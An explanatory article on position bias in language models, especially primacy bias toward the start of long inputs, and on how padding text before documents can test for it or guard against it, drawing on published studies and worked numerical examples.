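# Position bias toward the start of long inputs, and padding as a test for it

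## What it means for a model to rely on the start of a document

A language model is given a ten-page court opinion and a one-sentence claim, and it correctly answers that the opinion supports the claim. It may have used all ten pages, or it may have relied almost entirely on page one, where the judge summarised the dispute and announced the outcome. The correct answer doesn't show which of these happened, but the difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model on opinions where the judge doesn't settle the point until page seven.

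Language models often make better use of text near the start of a long input than of text further on. Many kinds of document also put their most informative sentences first. For either reason, a model can score well on a long-document benchmark while using little beyond each document's opening. Some benchmark designers therefore put extra text before each document, so that its opening is no longer at the start of the input.

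### What reaches the model

Models take in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, so the ten-page opinion is roughly 4,000 tokens. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. BERT, an early Google model that researchers widely used to classify text, has a limit of 512 tokens, a little more than one page. Anthropic lists a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, about 250 times the length of the opinion.

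When a text exceeds the limit, software truncates (shortens) it, usually by dropping the end. A truncation function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, drops tokens from the end by default, but the user can choose to drop them from the start instead. The 2019 paper *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* compares keeping the first 510 tokens, the last 510, and the first 128 together with the last 382. Keeping tokens from both ends gave the best results on both datasets in the comparison. When the input is a pair of texts, such as an opinion and a claim, the user can also choose which one to shorten, as Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* explains for its own software. Text may be truncated even when the model has a large context window, because whoever runs the evaluation may have set a lower limit or left one in place from an older model.

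Most current models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in the text draw on other positions and gives each of them a weight. The weights depend on both the tokens and their positions, so a sentence can count for more or less because of where it appears, regardless of its meaning.

The court example is a natural language inference (NLI) task, which means deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another, the hypothesis. *LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) is a large NLI dataset built from US court opinions, and its long premises have a median length of 3,692 tokens. In one premise, the plaintiffs argued that the city of Fort Thomas had violated their son's rights by failing to lower the speed limit on a street. The opinion entails the hypothesis that the city did not act affirmatively to create or increase the risk of harm, and contradicts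 the same hypothesis without the "not". The deciding passage is the court's finding that managing traffic is too indirect to count as an "affirmative act". Other passages could mislead a careless reader, because the court also grants that the city knew of the danger and chose not to heed the warning.

Suppose an opinion like this one began by saying that the city had created no danger. That sentence would be a leading cue, which is text in the opening that lets a model guess the right answer without reading on. A cue can also be much cruder, such as a mismatch in topic. If the opening is about a tax dispute and the hypothesis is about speed limits, "neutral" is a good guess after two sentences.

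### Position bias, primacy and recency

Position bias is a difference in how well a model uses the same information depending on where it stands in the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put this formally. Take a question and K pieces of text, one of which contains the answer. Arrange the pieces in some order π, give the model the question and the arranged text, and record the share of questions it answers correctly, e(π). A model without position bias scores about the same whatever the order. The size of the bias is the gap between its best and worst scores, over orders that put the answering piece in different places:

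Δ = max e(π) − min e(π)

The formula covers two situations that are easy to confuse. In a multiple-choice test, the pieces are the answer options, and the bias is a preference for, say, option A regardless of its content. In a long input, the pieces are documents or passages. Results from one situation do not carry over to the other. The models that Li and colleagues tested generally did best when the correct option came first, but with twenty documents, most did better when the answer was at either end than in the middle. The bias is also not always large. On the English twenty-document task, the gap ranged from 2.1 to 6.8 percentage points across eight models, and performance varied even less by position when models wrote out long reasoning before answering.

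Primacy bias is position bias in favour of text near the start, and recency bias is position bias in favour of text near the end. The words come from psychology, where the serial-position effect is people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measure both against the middle of the input, as do Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*:

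primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

A model can have both a primacy bias and a recency bias. If it answers 80% of questions correctly with the evidence at the start, 70% with it in the middle and 85% with it at the end, its primacy bias is 10 points and its recency bias is 15, both measured against the middle. A model with a primacy bias can therefore still do best when the evidence is at the end.

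These measurements require text whose parts can be reordered without changing its meaning, such as a list of ten search results. The paragraphs of a court opinion mostly cannot be reordered, because paragraph eight may answer an argument that paragraph seven sets out. Adding text in front of the document avoids this problem, because it moves the whole document later in the input while keeping its paragraphs in order.

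### Three causes, one symptom

If an evaluator deletes everything after page one and the score doesn't change, the first page was enough to earn that score. This could happen for three different reasons.

The documents may be front-loaded, stating their most informative content early, as news articles often do. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, published in 2019, reports that summarization systems rely too heavily on this pattern and produce worse summaries as a result. But on front-loaded documents, even a model with no position bias can answer from the first page, because the information needed to answer the question is there.

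The software may instead have truncated the input, in which case the later pages never reached the model and the score can't show how it would have used them. *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023) notes that a model working from truncated text can be a strong baseline, and even beat more sophisticated systems, when the crucial information comes before the cutoff. Longer documents tend to spread their important content more evenly, so truncating them can seriously hurt performance.

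The remaining possibility is position bias. The model received the whole opinion, but the deciding passage on page seven affected the answer less than it would have on page one. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to move the passage without changing its wording. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) does this for retrievers, models that score how well a document matches a query. It compares pairs of documents that contain the same evidence sentence, at the beginning of one and the end of the other, and finds that retrievers tend to score the document higher when the sentence comes at the beginning.

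We can learn little from a single accuracy figure, as a hypothetical example shows. Three evaluations each use 100 opinions, each paired with one claim. The three NLI labels are equally common, so a blind guess is right a third of the time.

- In evaluation A, every opinion settles the point on page one. The model receives the full text and uses all pages equally well, but it follows the legal reasoning in only 70 cases and guesses in the other 30, getting 10 of those right.
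- In evaluation B, 70 opinions settle the point on page one and 30 do so later. The software cuts each opinion after page one. The model gets all 70 of the early cases right and guesses the rest.
- Evaluation C uses the same opinions as B, uncut, with a model that gives early text more weight.

| Evaluation | Correct where page one settles the point | Correct where a later page does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
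| A: front-loaded documents | 80 of 100 | no such cases | 80% |
| B: truncated input | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80% |
| C: position bias | 66 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 80% |

Sorting the questions by where the deciding passage is shows A, provided someone has found the passages. It does little to separate B from C, since 10 and 14 out of 30 could easily differ by chance. To separate those two, the evaluator has to count the tokens and look up the limit. Fixing A requires different documents, fixing B requires a higher limit, and fixing C requires a different model or a different way of presenting the text.

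Even the sorted figures for C need some caution, because questions that depend on a late passage may be harder. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, raise this objection to long-input results in general, arguing that a drop in the score reflects the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of handling a long input, as well as any preference for certain positions. To address this, they reduced the task to predicting the next word from a ten-word window, and slid the window along so that every word appeared at every position.

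Something close to the invented example happened in document search. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) tested more than twenty models that rank long documents by relevance to a query, and compared them with versions of the same models that received at most the first 512 tokens. On the standard collections, access to more of the document improved ranking quality by no more than 5% on average. To find out why, the researchers traced relevant passages in one large web collection back to their source documents, and estimated that about 86% began within the first 477 tokens. Even a model that could use long text therefore had little to gain from reading further.

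They then built a collection in which the relevant passage never began before token 512. The truncated versions, which could not see that passage, dropped to roughly the level of random ranking. Most of the models with access to the full text also did poorly at first, some of them no better than random. After further training on documents of the new kind, they beat a simpler method by as much as 13 to 28%. The simpler method scores each chunk of a document separately and keeps the best score. Since these models could use later text, Boytsov and colleagues conclude that they had overfitted to the early position of relevant passages in their original training data.

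The three causes are therefore distinct but not independent, since training on front-loaded documents can give a model a position bias. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) describes this effect in question answering, where a BERT model whose training questions were all answered in the first sentence came to depend heavily on the first few words.

### Padding as a test and padding as a safeguard

Padding here means text added to an input to change its length or the position of its existing text. (Engineers also use the word for filling short inputs out to a common length.) To run the padding test, a researcher puts extra text before the document, so that its opening is no longer at the start of the input, then asks the same questions again and checks whether accuracy falls. A fall suggests that the model was benefiting from the opening's position at the start. If accuracy holds, the position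 probably mattered little, at least for that amount of padding.

If we put one page of irrelevant text in front of every opinion in the three invented evaluations, A stays at 80%, as long as the extra length does no harm of its own. C falls by an amount that depends on how strong the bias is. B falls to 33% because truncation now keeps the added page and removes the entire opinion. Anyone who saw only B's result would diagnose a severe primacy bias, even though the model had received none of the opinion.

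Veseli and colleagues pad short reasoning problems with distractor text, which does not help to answer the question, and compare accuracy with the relevant passage at the start, in the middle and at the end. They chose models that did well enough on the problems without padding, because a model that fails the unpadded problems would score poorly at every position, and those flat results would look like an absence of bias.

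Bruno and Roth used padding for another purpose. They placed copied paragraphs in front of LawngNLI's long premises to limit models' reliance on cues near the start. A dataset designer can take this precaution without measuring whether it lowers accuracy. A high score on the padded dataset does not show that a model used the whole opinion, because a cue from the start of the opinion is still in the input, a page or so further down, and the model may find it there just as easily.

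Using padding as a test requires different evidence from using it as a safeguard. A test needs results from the same model on the same questions with and without padding, and a way to separate the effect of moving the original text from the effect of lengthening the input. The result is informative whether or not accuracy falls. A safeguard needs evidence about the dataset, including whether the original openings contained usable cues, whether models exploit those cues less after padding, and whether each padded premise still has the right label. Without these checks, padding is still a sensible precaution, but nobody knows how much protection it gives.

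## How strongly models favour early text

In published experiments, moving the evidence away from the start of the input has lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some models and not at all in others, and a few models do slightly better with late evidence. The type of model explains part of this spread. Models that turn a whole document into a list of numbers or a single label tend to depend more on the opening than models that write out an answer.

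### The U-shaped curve of 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that many later studies adapt. The researchers collected 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, and put that paragraph into a list of 10, 20 or 30 passages. A search system filled the rest of the list with the passages most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained the answer. The researchers then moved the answering paragraph up and down the list and counted how often the model's output included a correct answer. Each passage is about 100 tokens, so a list of twenty is roughly 2,000 tokens long, a little over half the length of a typical LawngNLI premise.

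Accuracy was highest when the answering paragraph came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy could drop by more than 20 points. Liu and colleagues also tested the model with no passages, where it answered 56.1% of the questions from memory, and with only the answering paragraph, where it answered 88.3%. In lists of 20 and 30 passages, its accuracy at the worst position was below 56.1%, so it would have done better with no passages. A padding test benefits from the same two reference scores, because a model that already knows the answers has less accuracy to lose when the evidence moves.

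A larger context window did not help, as the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves on lists that fit into both. The task did make a difference. When the researchers replaced the passages with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the identifier paired with a given one, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, while several other models still did worst in the middle.

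A U-shaped curve complicates the padding test. Suppose an evaluator puts 4,000 tokens of padding before a 4,000-token opinion. The opening moves from the start of the input to the middle, which is the worst position. But a passage halfway through the opinion moves from the middle of the input to three-quarters of the way along, where the model may use it better. The two changes can partly cancel out in the overall score, so a small drop does not prove the bias is small.

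The effect looks smaller in newer models than in those from 2023. On the English twenty-document task that Li and colleagues ran in 2026, none of the eight models varied by more than 6.8 points across positions.

### Input length as a share of the context window

Studies after 2023 disagreed about whether the U-shape existed at all. Veseli and colleagues noticed that the studies that found it had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, whereas one that used about 100,000 tokens had not found it. They suspected that the number of tokens mattered less than how full the context window was, and defined

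relative length = input length ÷ context window

An input of 4,000 tokens has a relative length of about 0.5 for a model with an 8,000-token window, and about 0.03 for a model with a 128,000-token window.

The tests covered six open models, which anyone can download: Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B (8,000-token windows), Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B (32,000), and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B (128,000). The test material came from four sets of 100 short problems. One problem states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question asks about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. A reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires both statements. Half the correct answers are "true", so guessing gets 50% right.

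The researchers worked each problem into a short narrative and placed it first, in the middle or last among distractor text that filled the input to between 6% and 100% of the model's window. At each length they calculated primacy and recency by the formulas given earlier, calling the results intensities, and added a third number for the loss in the middle:

middle-loss intensity = primacy intensity + recency intensity if both are positive, and otherwise 0

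The model in the earlier example has a primacy bias of 10 points and a recency bias of 15, so its middle-loss intensity is 25 points. Subtracting the recency bias from the primacy bias gives the difference between the first and last positions, here −5 points.

Primacy intensity stayed fairly stable until the input filled about half the window, then dropped steeply. On retrieval questions it fell below zero at the halfway mark, so the models found information at the start less reliably than in the middle. Recency intensity rose up to the same mark, then levelled off. The U-shape was therefore most pronounced in shorter inputs, at about 25% of the window for reasoning and 38% for retrieval. It disappeared in longer inputs because the start lost its advantage. With its window full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant text came last and worst when it came first.

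These results complicate padding tests on models with small windows. A LawngNLI premise of median length, 3,692 tokens, fills about 45% of an 8,000-token window. Doubling its length with padding fills about 90%, and the models that Veseli and colleagues tested had lost their primacy bias well before that point. The padding therefore makes two changes at once, moving the opening and filling the window. In a 128,000-token window, the same premise fills about 3%, and a little under 6% when doubled. Both figures are below the shortest relative length in the study, so its results only suggest that a primacy bias is likely there.

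Results on the paired questions suggest that position mainly affects whether a model finds the relevant text, and has less effect on what it can work out from that text. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and only 38% when it had not. Position also made much less difference to reasoning after a correct retrieval answer. The comparison isn't controlled, since problems with a correct retrieval answer may simply be easier, though Veseli and colleagues argue that the problems within each set are equally complex.

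### When only the first passage has an advantage

In *Lost in the Middle*, models did nearly as well when the answering passage came last as when it came first. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in models that use Wikipedia passages to answer questions about photographs. For each question, they built three prompts of ten passages, which differed only in whether the answering passage came first, in the middle or last. The other nine were wrong passages that a search system had ranked highly, and their order stayed the same.

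On a benchmark called InfoSeek, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of 496 questions correctly with the answering passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. The formulas give

primacy intensity = 45.2 − 32.3 = 12.9 points

recency intensity = 28.6 − 32.3 = −3.7 points

middle-loss intensity = 0, because recency intensity is negative

The model has a clear primacy bias and no recency bias. Two other models and a second benchmark, E-VQA, gave similar gaps between first and last:

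| Model | Benchmark | Answer first | Answer last | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 45.2% | 28.6% | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 63.2% | 36.8% | 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 40.1% | 22.2% | 17.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | E-VQA | 59.1% | 35.9% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InfoSeek | 51.6% | 35.5% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | E-VQA | 65.6% | 47.4% | 18.2 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. Only Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA showed a slight U-shape, scoring 3 points higher when the answer came last than when it was in the middle.

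Removing the photographs and changing nothing else left the gap at least as large in all three combinations tested, so the photographs did not cause it. The gap varied somewhat with model size. On InfoSeek, it was 14.5 points for a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 16.5 points at 7 billion and 10.5 points at 32 billion. The task mattered more than size. On text-only questions from the same collection that *Lost in the Middle* used, the three models in the table had gaps of only 5.2 to 7.4 points.

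The errors suggest that the first passage's influence comes more from its position than from its relevance. When one model was asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, the passage containing the answer came last. The model instead named the operator of the Munich underground, which it took from the first passage. It could have used that passage because it came first or because the search system had ranked it most relevant. To find out, Liu, Gu and colleagues reversed the order of the wrong passages. In the resulting errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took its answer 73 times from the passage ranked least relevant, which was now first, and 7 times from the one ranked most relevant.

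They also gave the model two passages that both contained the answer. Accuracy on these 240 questions was 50.8% with an answering passage only in first place and 34.6% with one only in last place. With answering passages in both places, accuracy was 53.8%, and the gain over first place alone could be due to chance. If someone copies text to the front of a document, the copy will therefore probably matter more than the original, at least with models like these.

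In practice, the passage containing the answer rarely moves from one end of the list to the other. Liu, Gu and colleagues took questions for which a real search had already ranked that passage in the top ten. Moving it to first place raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.8%, which again could be chance. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) reports similarly small effects in realistic searches. It attributes them to search systems ranking misleading passages near the top along with useful ones, so that a favoured position increases the influence of both. The top ten contained at least one highly distracting passage on more than 60% of queries. Arranging passages to suit a model's position bias did no better than shuffling them.

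### Models that favour late text

Some models show little primacy bias, or a slight preference for the end. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B in five languages, using 2,000 questions per language. They placed the relevant passage first, in the middle or last among passages picked at random from the same dataset. These are the results when the prompt said nothing about which passages were relevant:

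| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: first / middle / last | Llama3-8B: first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 / 94.5 / 95.6% | 95.1 / 94.6 / 93.0% |
| Russian | 93.4 / 94.4 / 93.9% | 90.6 / 88.8 / 86.6% |
| German | 64.4 / 62.8 / 64.9% | 71.9 / 66.8 / 64.6% |
| Hindi | 61.9 / 60.9 / 64.3% | 72.9 / 67.6 / 64.4% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 / 70.7 / 70.0% | 73.7 / 70.7 / 65.6% |

Llama3-8B scored highest in every language when the passage came first, by 2.1 to 8.5 points over its score when the passage came last. Qwen2.5-7B's preference for late positions is weak on these figures, although Menschikov and colleagues describe the model as favouring them. The preference reaches 2.4 points in Hindi, is about half a point in English, Russian and German, and reverses in Vietnamese. It is safer to conclude that this model has little position bias on this task. The direction of the bias seems to depend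 more on the model than on the language, but two models are too few to show how common each pattern is.

Qwen2.5-7B shows almost no primacy bias, while the related vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a lot. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason is the choice of wrong passages. A random passage is usually about something else, so a model can reject it in any position, whereas a highly ranked wrong passage may contain a plausible answer that the model could choose over the right one when it comes first. The English scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for position to affect them.

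Prompt wording can make the effect much larger. In another version of the test, the prompt gave every passage, including the correct one, a relevance score of zero and told the model to say it had no answer if nothing was relevant. Llama3-8B's accuracy in Hindi was then 30.9% with the correct passage first and 3.8% with it last. If evaluators also change the prompt when they add padding, for instance by warning that some of the text is irrelevant, they can't attribute the whole change in accuracy to position.

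### Leading models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models from the larger developers often find a stated fact equally well anywhere in a long input. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a Claude model on a large set of pharmaceutical records, with questions asking for values identified by drug, target and assay. Accuracy did not dip in the middle, even when the input filled 97.5% of the context window. However, each question had exactly one matching record, and the paper suggests that such records may be much easier to find than a relevant passage of prose.

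Position bias varies between models on the same test. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while ChatGPT-5-mini fell to about 80% accuracy when the fact was exactly halfway through the input. Claude-4.5-haiku had the most pronounced U-shape, and its accuracy on inference questions dropped to nearly 50% in the middle before recovering towards the end. A prompt telling the models not to make things up caused ChatGPT-5-mini to fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of inputs that filled more than 60% of its context window.

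*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026), which tested GPT-5, GPT-4, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5, concludes that newer models have largely overcome the loss of accuracy on information in the middle of an input. But accuracy in detecting depression fell to about 50–53% once inputs exceeded roughly 70,000 tokens. A model can therefore lose accuracy as inputs get longer even if it is insensitive to position. Its score in a padding test would then fall even though it doesn't favour the opening.

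Some position effects remain large on mathematical problems. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi k2.5, on 50 school-level word problems, each padded with filler to about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, Kimi k2.5 solved 40%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and a Qwen model 4%. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone. Adding the second copy in the middle instead gave mixed results, raising Kimi k2.5 to 92% but leaving the Qwen model at 4%. These comparisons show that some models do better with the problem at the end than in the middle, but they don't measure whether the start does better than the end.

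Two versions of the same model can also differ. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it was trained further on long texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the correct answer a particularly low probability when the relevant sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

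On simple lookup, several leading models of 2025 and 2026 have no measurable position bias. Where a bias remains, models mostly do worse when the evidence is in the middle. ChatGPT-5-mini and Claude-4.5-haiku do better with evidence at the start than in the middle, but they recover towards the end, unlike the models in *Lost at the End*. Developers have since released successors to many of these models, so the figures are only a first guess for current ones.

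### Models that turn a document into a vector

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. A search engine can then compare a query's vector with those of millions of documents, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an embedding model has a primacy bias, the vector reflects the start of a document more than the rest, and a search for something on page seven may miss the document.

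Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, measured this directly. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into documents of up to 8,192 tokens, and compared the vector of each document with the vector of each article on its own. They used every possible order of the articles, so that each one appeared in every position and differences in content could not explain the result. For documents made of three articles, the average similarities were:

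| Model and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In German, the mGTE vector for all three articles was almost the same as the vector for the first article alone. In English, the model represented the three much more evenly, so a test in one language may not predict the result in another. The pattern also changed with the number of articles. In German documents of six articles, the mGTE document vector's similarity was 0.66 to the first article, 0.44 to the second and 0.61 to the fifth, and the difference between the first and fifth was not significant. A similarity gap of 0.3 can't be converted into a number of missed documents without running actual searches.

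In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) ran something close to a padding test, inserting meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end of a document and measuring how much the document's vector changed. Inserting it at the beginning reduced similarity to the original vector by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. The effect varied with how a model encodes token positions. For models with rotary encodings, which many current language models also use, average similarity fell to 0.819 when the text was inserted at the beginning and 0.968 when it was inserted at the end. For models with ALiBi, another position-encoding method, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999.

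Text inserted at the beginning both takes the favoured position and pushes the original opening out of it, so Lee and colleagues also estimated how much each sentence contributed to a document's vector. Later sentences contributed less, even after the researchers shuffled them, so the trend was not simply due to writers putting important sentences first. In the shuffled documents, the correlation between a sentence's position and its contribution was between −0.08 and −0.13. The trend is reliable but weak, and many other things affect a sentence's contribution.

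The paired comparison in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, mentioned earlier, points the same way. One query asks which country Wonyong Sung is a citizen of. The sentence describing Sung as a South Korean professor comes either before or after a list of other people with the same given name. The researchers built 250 such pairs and calculated

t = average difference in score ÷ standard error of that difference

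With 250 pairs, a t value beyond 1.97 in either direction is statistically significant at the 5% level. Every retriever compared significantly preferred early evidence, and the preference was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and Contriever-MSMARCO. t measures how consistent a preference is, so a small difference that occurs in almost every pair can produce a large t. t doesn't measure how many places a document would drop in search results.

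The same study found that retrievers prefer shorter documents. An evidence sentence on its own scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, even though the evidence came first both times. Padding can therefore lower a document's score just by making it longer. A fair test of position has to compare documents of equal length, for instance by putting the same padding before the document in one version and after it in the other.

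The text encoder of an image search model can depend on the start even more heavily. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, divided captions into six segments, masked all but one, and moved that one through all six positions. Long-CLIP ranked the right image first in 58.1% of searches when the caption's first segment was at the start, and in 27.8% when the same segment was at the end. Segments from later in the caption also worked best at the start, so the result was not due to the first segment being the most informative.

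Training can change this preference for the start. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) further trained retrievers on documents whose evidence was always near the beginning, always in the middle or always near the end, then moved evidence through ten positions in test documents. Both models it examined most closely gave the highest similarity to the first position after training on early evidence, and to the ninth after training on late evidence. A tester who knows a retriever's training data can therefore reasonably guess which position it will favour.

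### A classifier that loses the evidence after 100 tokens

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a text and a multiple-choice question together and gives each option a probability, similar to how BERT-style models handle NLI. They took 177 short texts with known answers, such as customer comments to classify as positive, neutral or negative, and inserted each one into a document of office notices about 1,800 tokens long. They raised Laya's usual limit of 512 tokens to 2,048 so that the model received the whole document.

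With the relevant text at the very start, Laya answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. When 100 tokens of office notices came first, accuracy fell to 38.4%. The document was the same length in both cases, so length cannot explain the difference. Further training on short texts raised accuracy at the start to 81.9%, but it still fell to 34.5% when 100 tokens came first. With further training that included long documents, the drop was much smaller, from 84.2% to 74.0%. The two retrained versions would have scored almost equally on a benchmark of short texts.

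In 600-token documents, the original model scored 57.6% with the relevant text at the start, 35.0% with it in the middle and 41.8% with it at the end. Primacy intensity, the start score minus the middle score, is therefore 22.6 points. Recency intensity, the end score minus the middle score, is 6.8 points, which is within the range of chance. Text placed after the relevant text also lowered accuracy, though less than text placed before it. The original model scored 79% on the short texts alone, 62% with 800 tokens of notices after them and 51% with the notices before them. However, with 100 tokens before the relevant text, accuracy did not fall further as the researchers added text after it, lengthening the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens.

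When Laya received two adjacent comments with conflicting sentiments, however, its answer matched the later one 68% of the time. A model may find evidence most easily at the start of an input and still give an answer that matches the later of two conflicting passages. This could matter for court opinions, where judges often set out an argument before rejecting it.

Khan and T also show why a tester has to check the token limit. When the relevant text lay entirely beyond the limit, the original model scored 26.4%, about the same as guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when it received the text, so a user could not detect the problem from the model's probabilities.

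Laya's losses are probably larger than they would be with real documents. The relevant texts were only 20 to 60 tokens long and written by another AI model, and the surrounding notices had nothing to do with the question. In a court opinion, almost every paragraph concerns the case, and several may support the same conclusion.

### Where to expect an advantage for the start

Embedding models and retrievers favour early text most consistently, on inputs from short captions to documents of 8,000 tokens, unless their training included evidence from later in the text. Small classifiers trained on short inputs may do the same, but the direct evidence comes from a single model.

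Among models that write answers, smaller open ones are the most likely to favour the start, particularly when the input is short relative to the context window and the other passages contain tempting wrong answers. They could then plausibly lose 10 to 25 points when the evidence moves from first place to last. If the other passages are unrelated, the loss is more likely to be under 10 points, and some models show none. Once the input fills more than half the window, the start may become the worst place for evidence. For the leading models of 2025 and 2026, it is reasonable to expect no effect when the task is to look up a stated fact. When the answer requires an inference, their weak point is more likely to be the middle of the input.

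The expected size of the effect determines how many questions a test needs. *Lost at the End* used 496 questions to measure a gap of 16.5 points to within about 4 points either way. That margin would be too wide to detect a 2-point change in a model's accuracy. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 questions, and detecting a 2-point change reliably would take more.

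## Why models come to favour early text

Part of the preference for early text comes from how language models are built and can be measured before any training. Training can then strengthen, weaken or reverse it. When padding is added before a document, a model that favours the first positions in the input will favour the padding, but one that favours text that reads like an opening may still favour the start of the original document.

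### Causal attention

Models that write text token by token use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each of the model's layers replaces every token's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors that the token can draw on. From the second layer on, those vectors are already mixtures, and all of them contain some of the first token.

Take four tokens that give equal weight to everything they can draw on. After one layer, token 1 contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, token 3 is a third of each of the first three, and token 4 is a quarter of each of the four. In the second layer, token 4 averages these four mixtures. Token 1 is in all of them, so its share is

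(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.52

Token 2 is missing from the first mixture, so its share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.27. Token 3 gets 0.15 and token 4 gets 0.06. A third layer would raise token 1's share to 0.72. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so these shares indicate how much each token can affect the answer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in networks with attention alone, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. They also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. The networks still did better when the match came earlier, and adding layers strengthened this bias.

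Real models do not end up relying on the first token alone, because two parts of their design push the other way. One is the position encoding, which tells the model where tokens are and often reduces the weight of distant ones. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance at a fixed rate m. Wu and colleagues show that the most influential token is then about

x* = t ÷ (e^m − 1)

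tokens back from the current one, where t is the number of layers. If m is 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back with ten layers and 190 with twenty. Extra layers therefore move the peak toward the start of the input, and a steeper penalty moves it toward the end. Rotary encodings have a similar but weaker effect.

The other part is the residual connection, which adds each token's previous vector to attention's output, so some of the token passes through the layer unchanged. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives exact formulas for the shares with and without residual connections. The table applies them to the four tokens, first alone and then with two padding tokens in front. With residual connections, each layer's output is half attention and half the previous vector.

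| Two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | none |
| Attention only, padded | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| With residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 | none |
| With residual connections, padded | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Residual connections turn the steady decline into a U-shape. With these connections, padding makes token 1 lose more than half its share, while token 4 loses little. The shares within the document also become more even, with token 1's falling from about 1.6 times token 3's to about 1.2 times. If causal attention is the cause, padding should therefore reduce the opening's influence, whatever the padding contains. The distance penalty should make no difference, because adding text in front doesn't change the opening's distance from the end of the input.

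Real models do not weight tokens equally, but their overall pattern is similar. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change to each input token affected the last token's vector in a 24-layer Qwen2 model, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. Before any training, influence was U-shaped, highest near the start and end of the input, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. After training, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, up from about 100 times.

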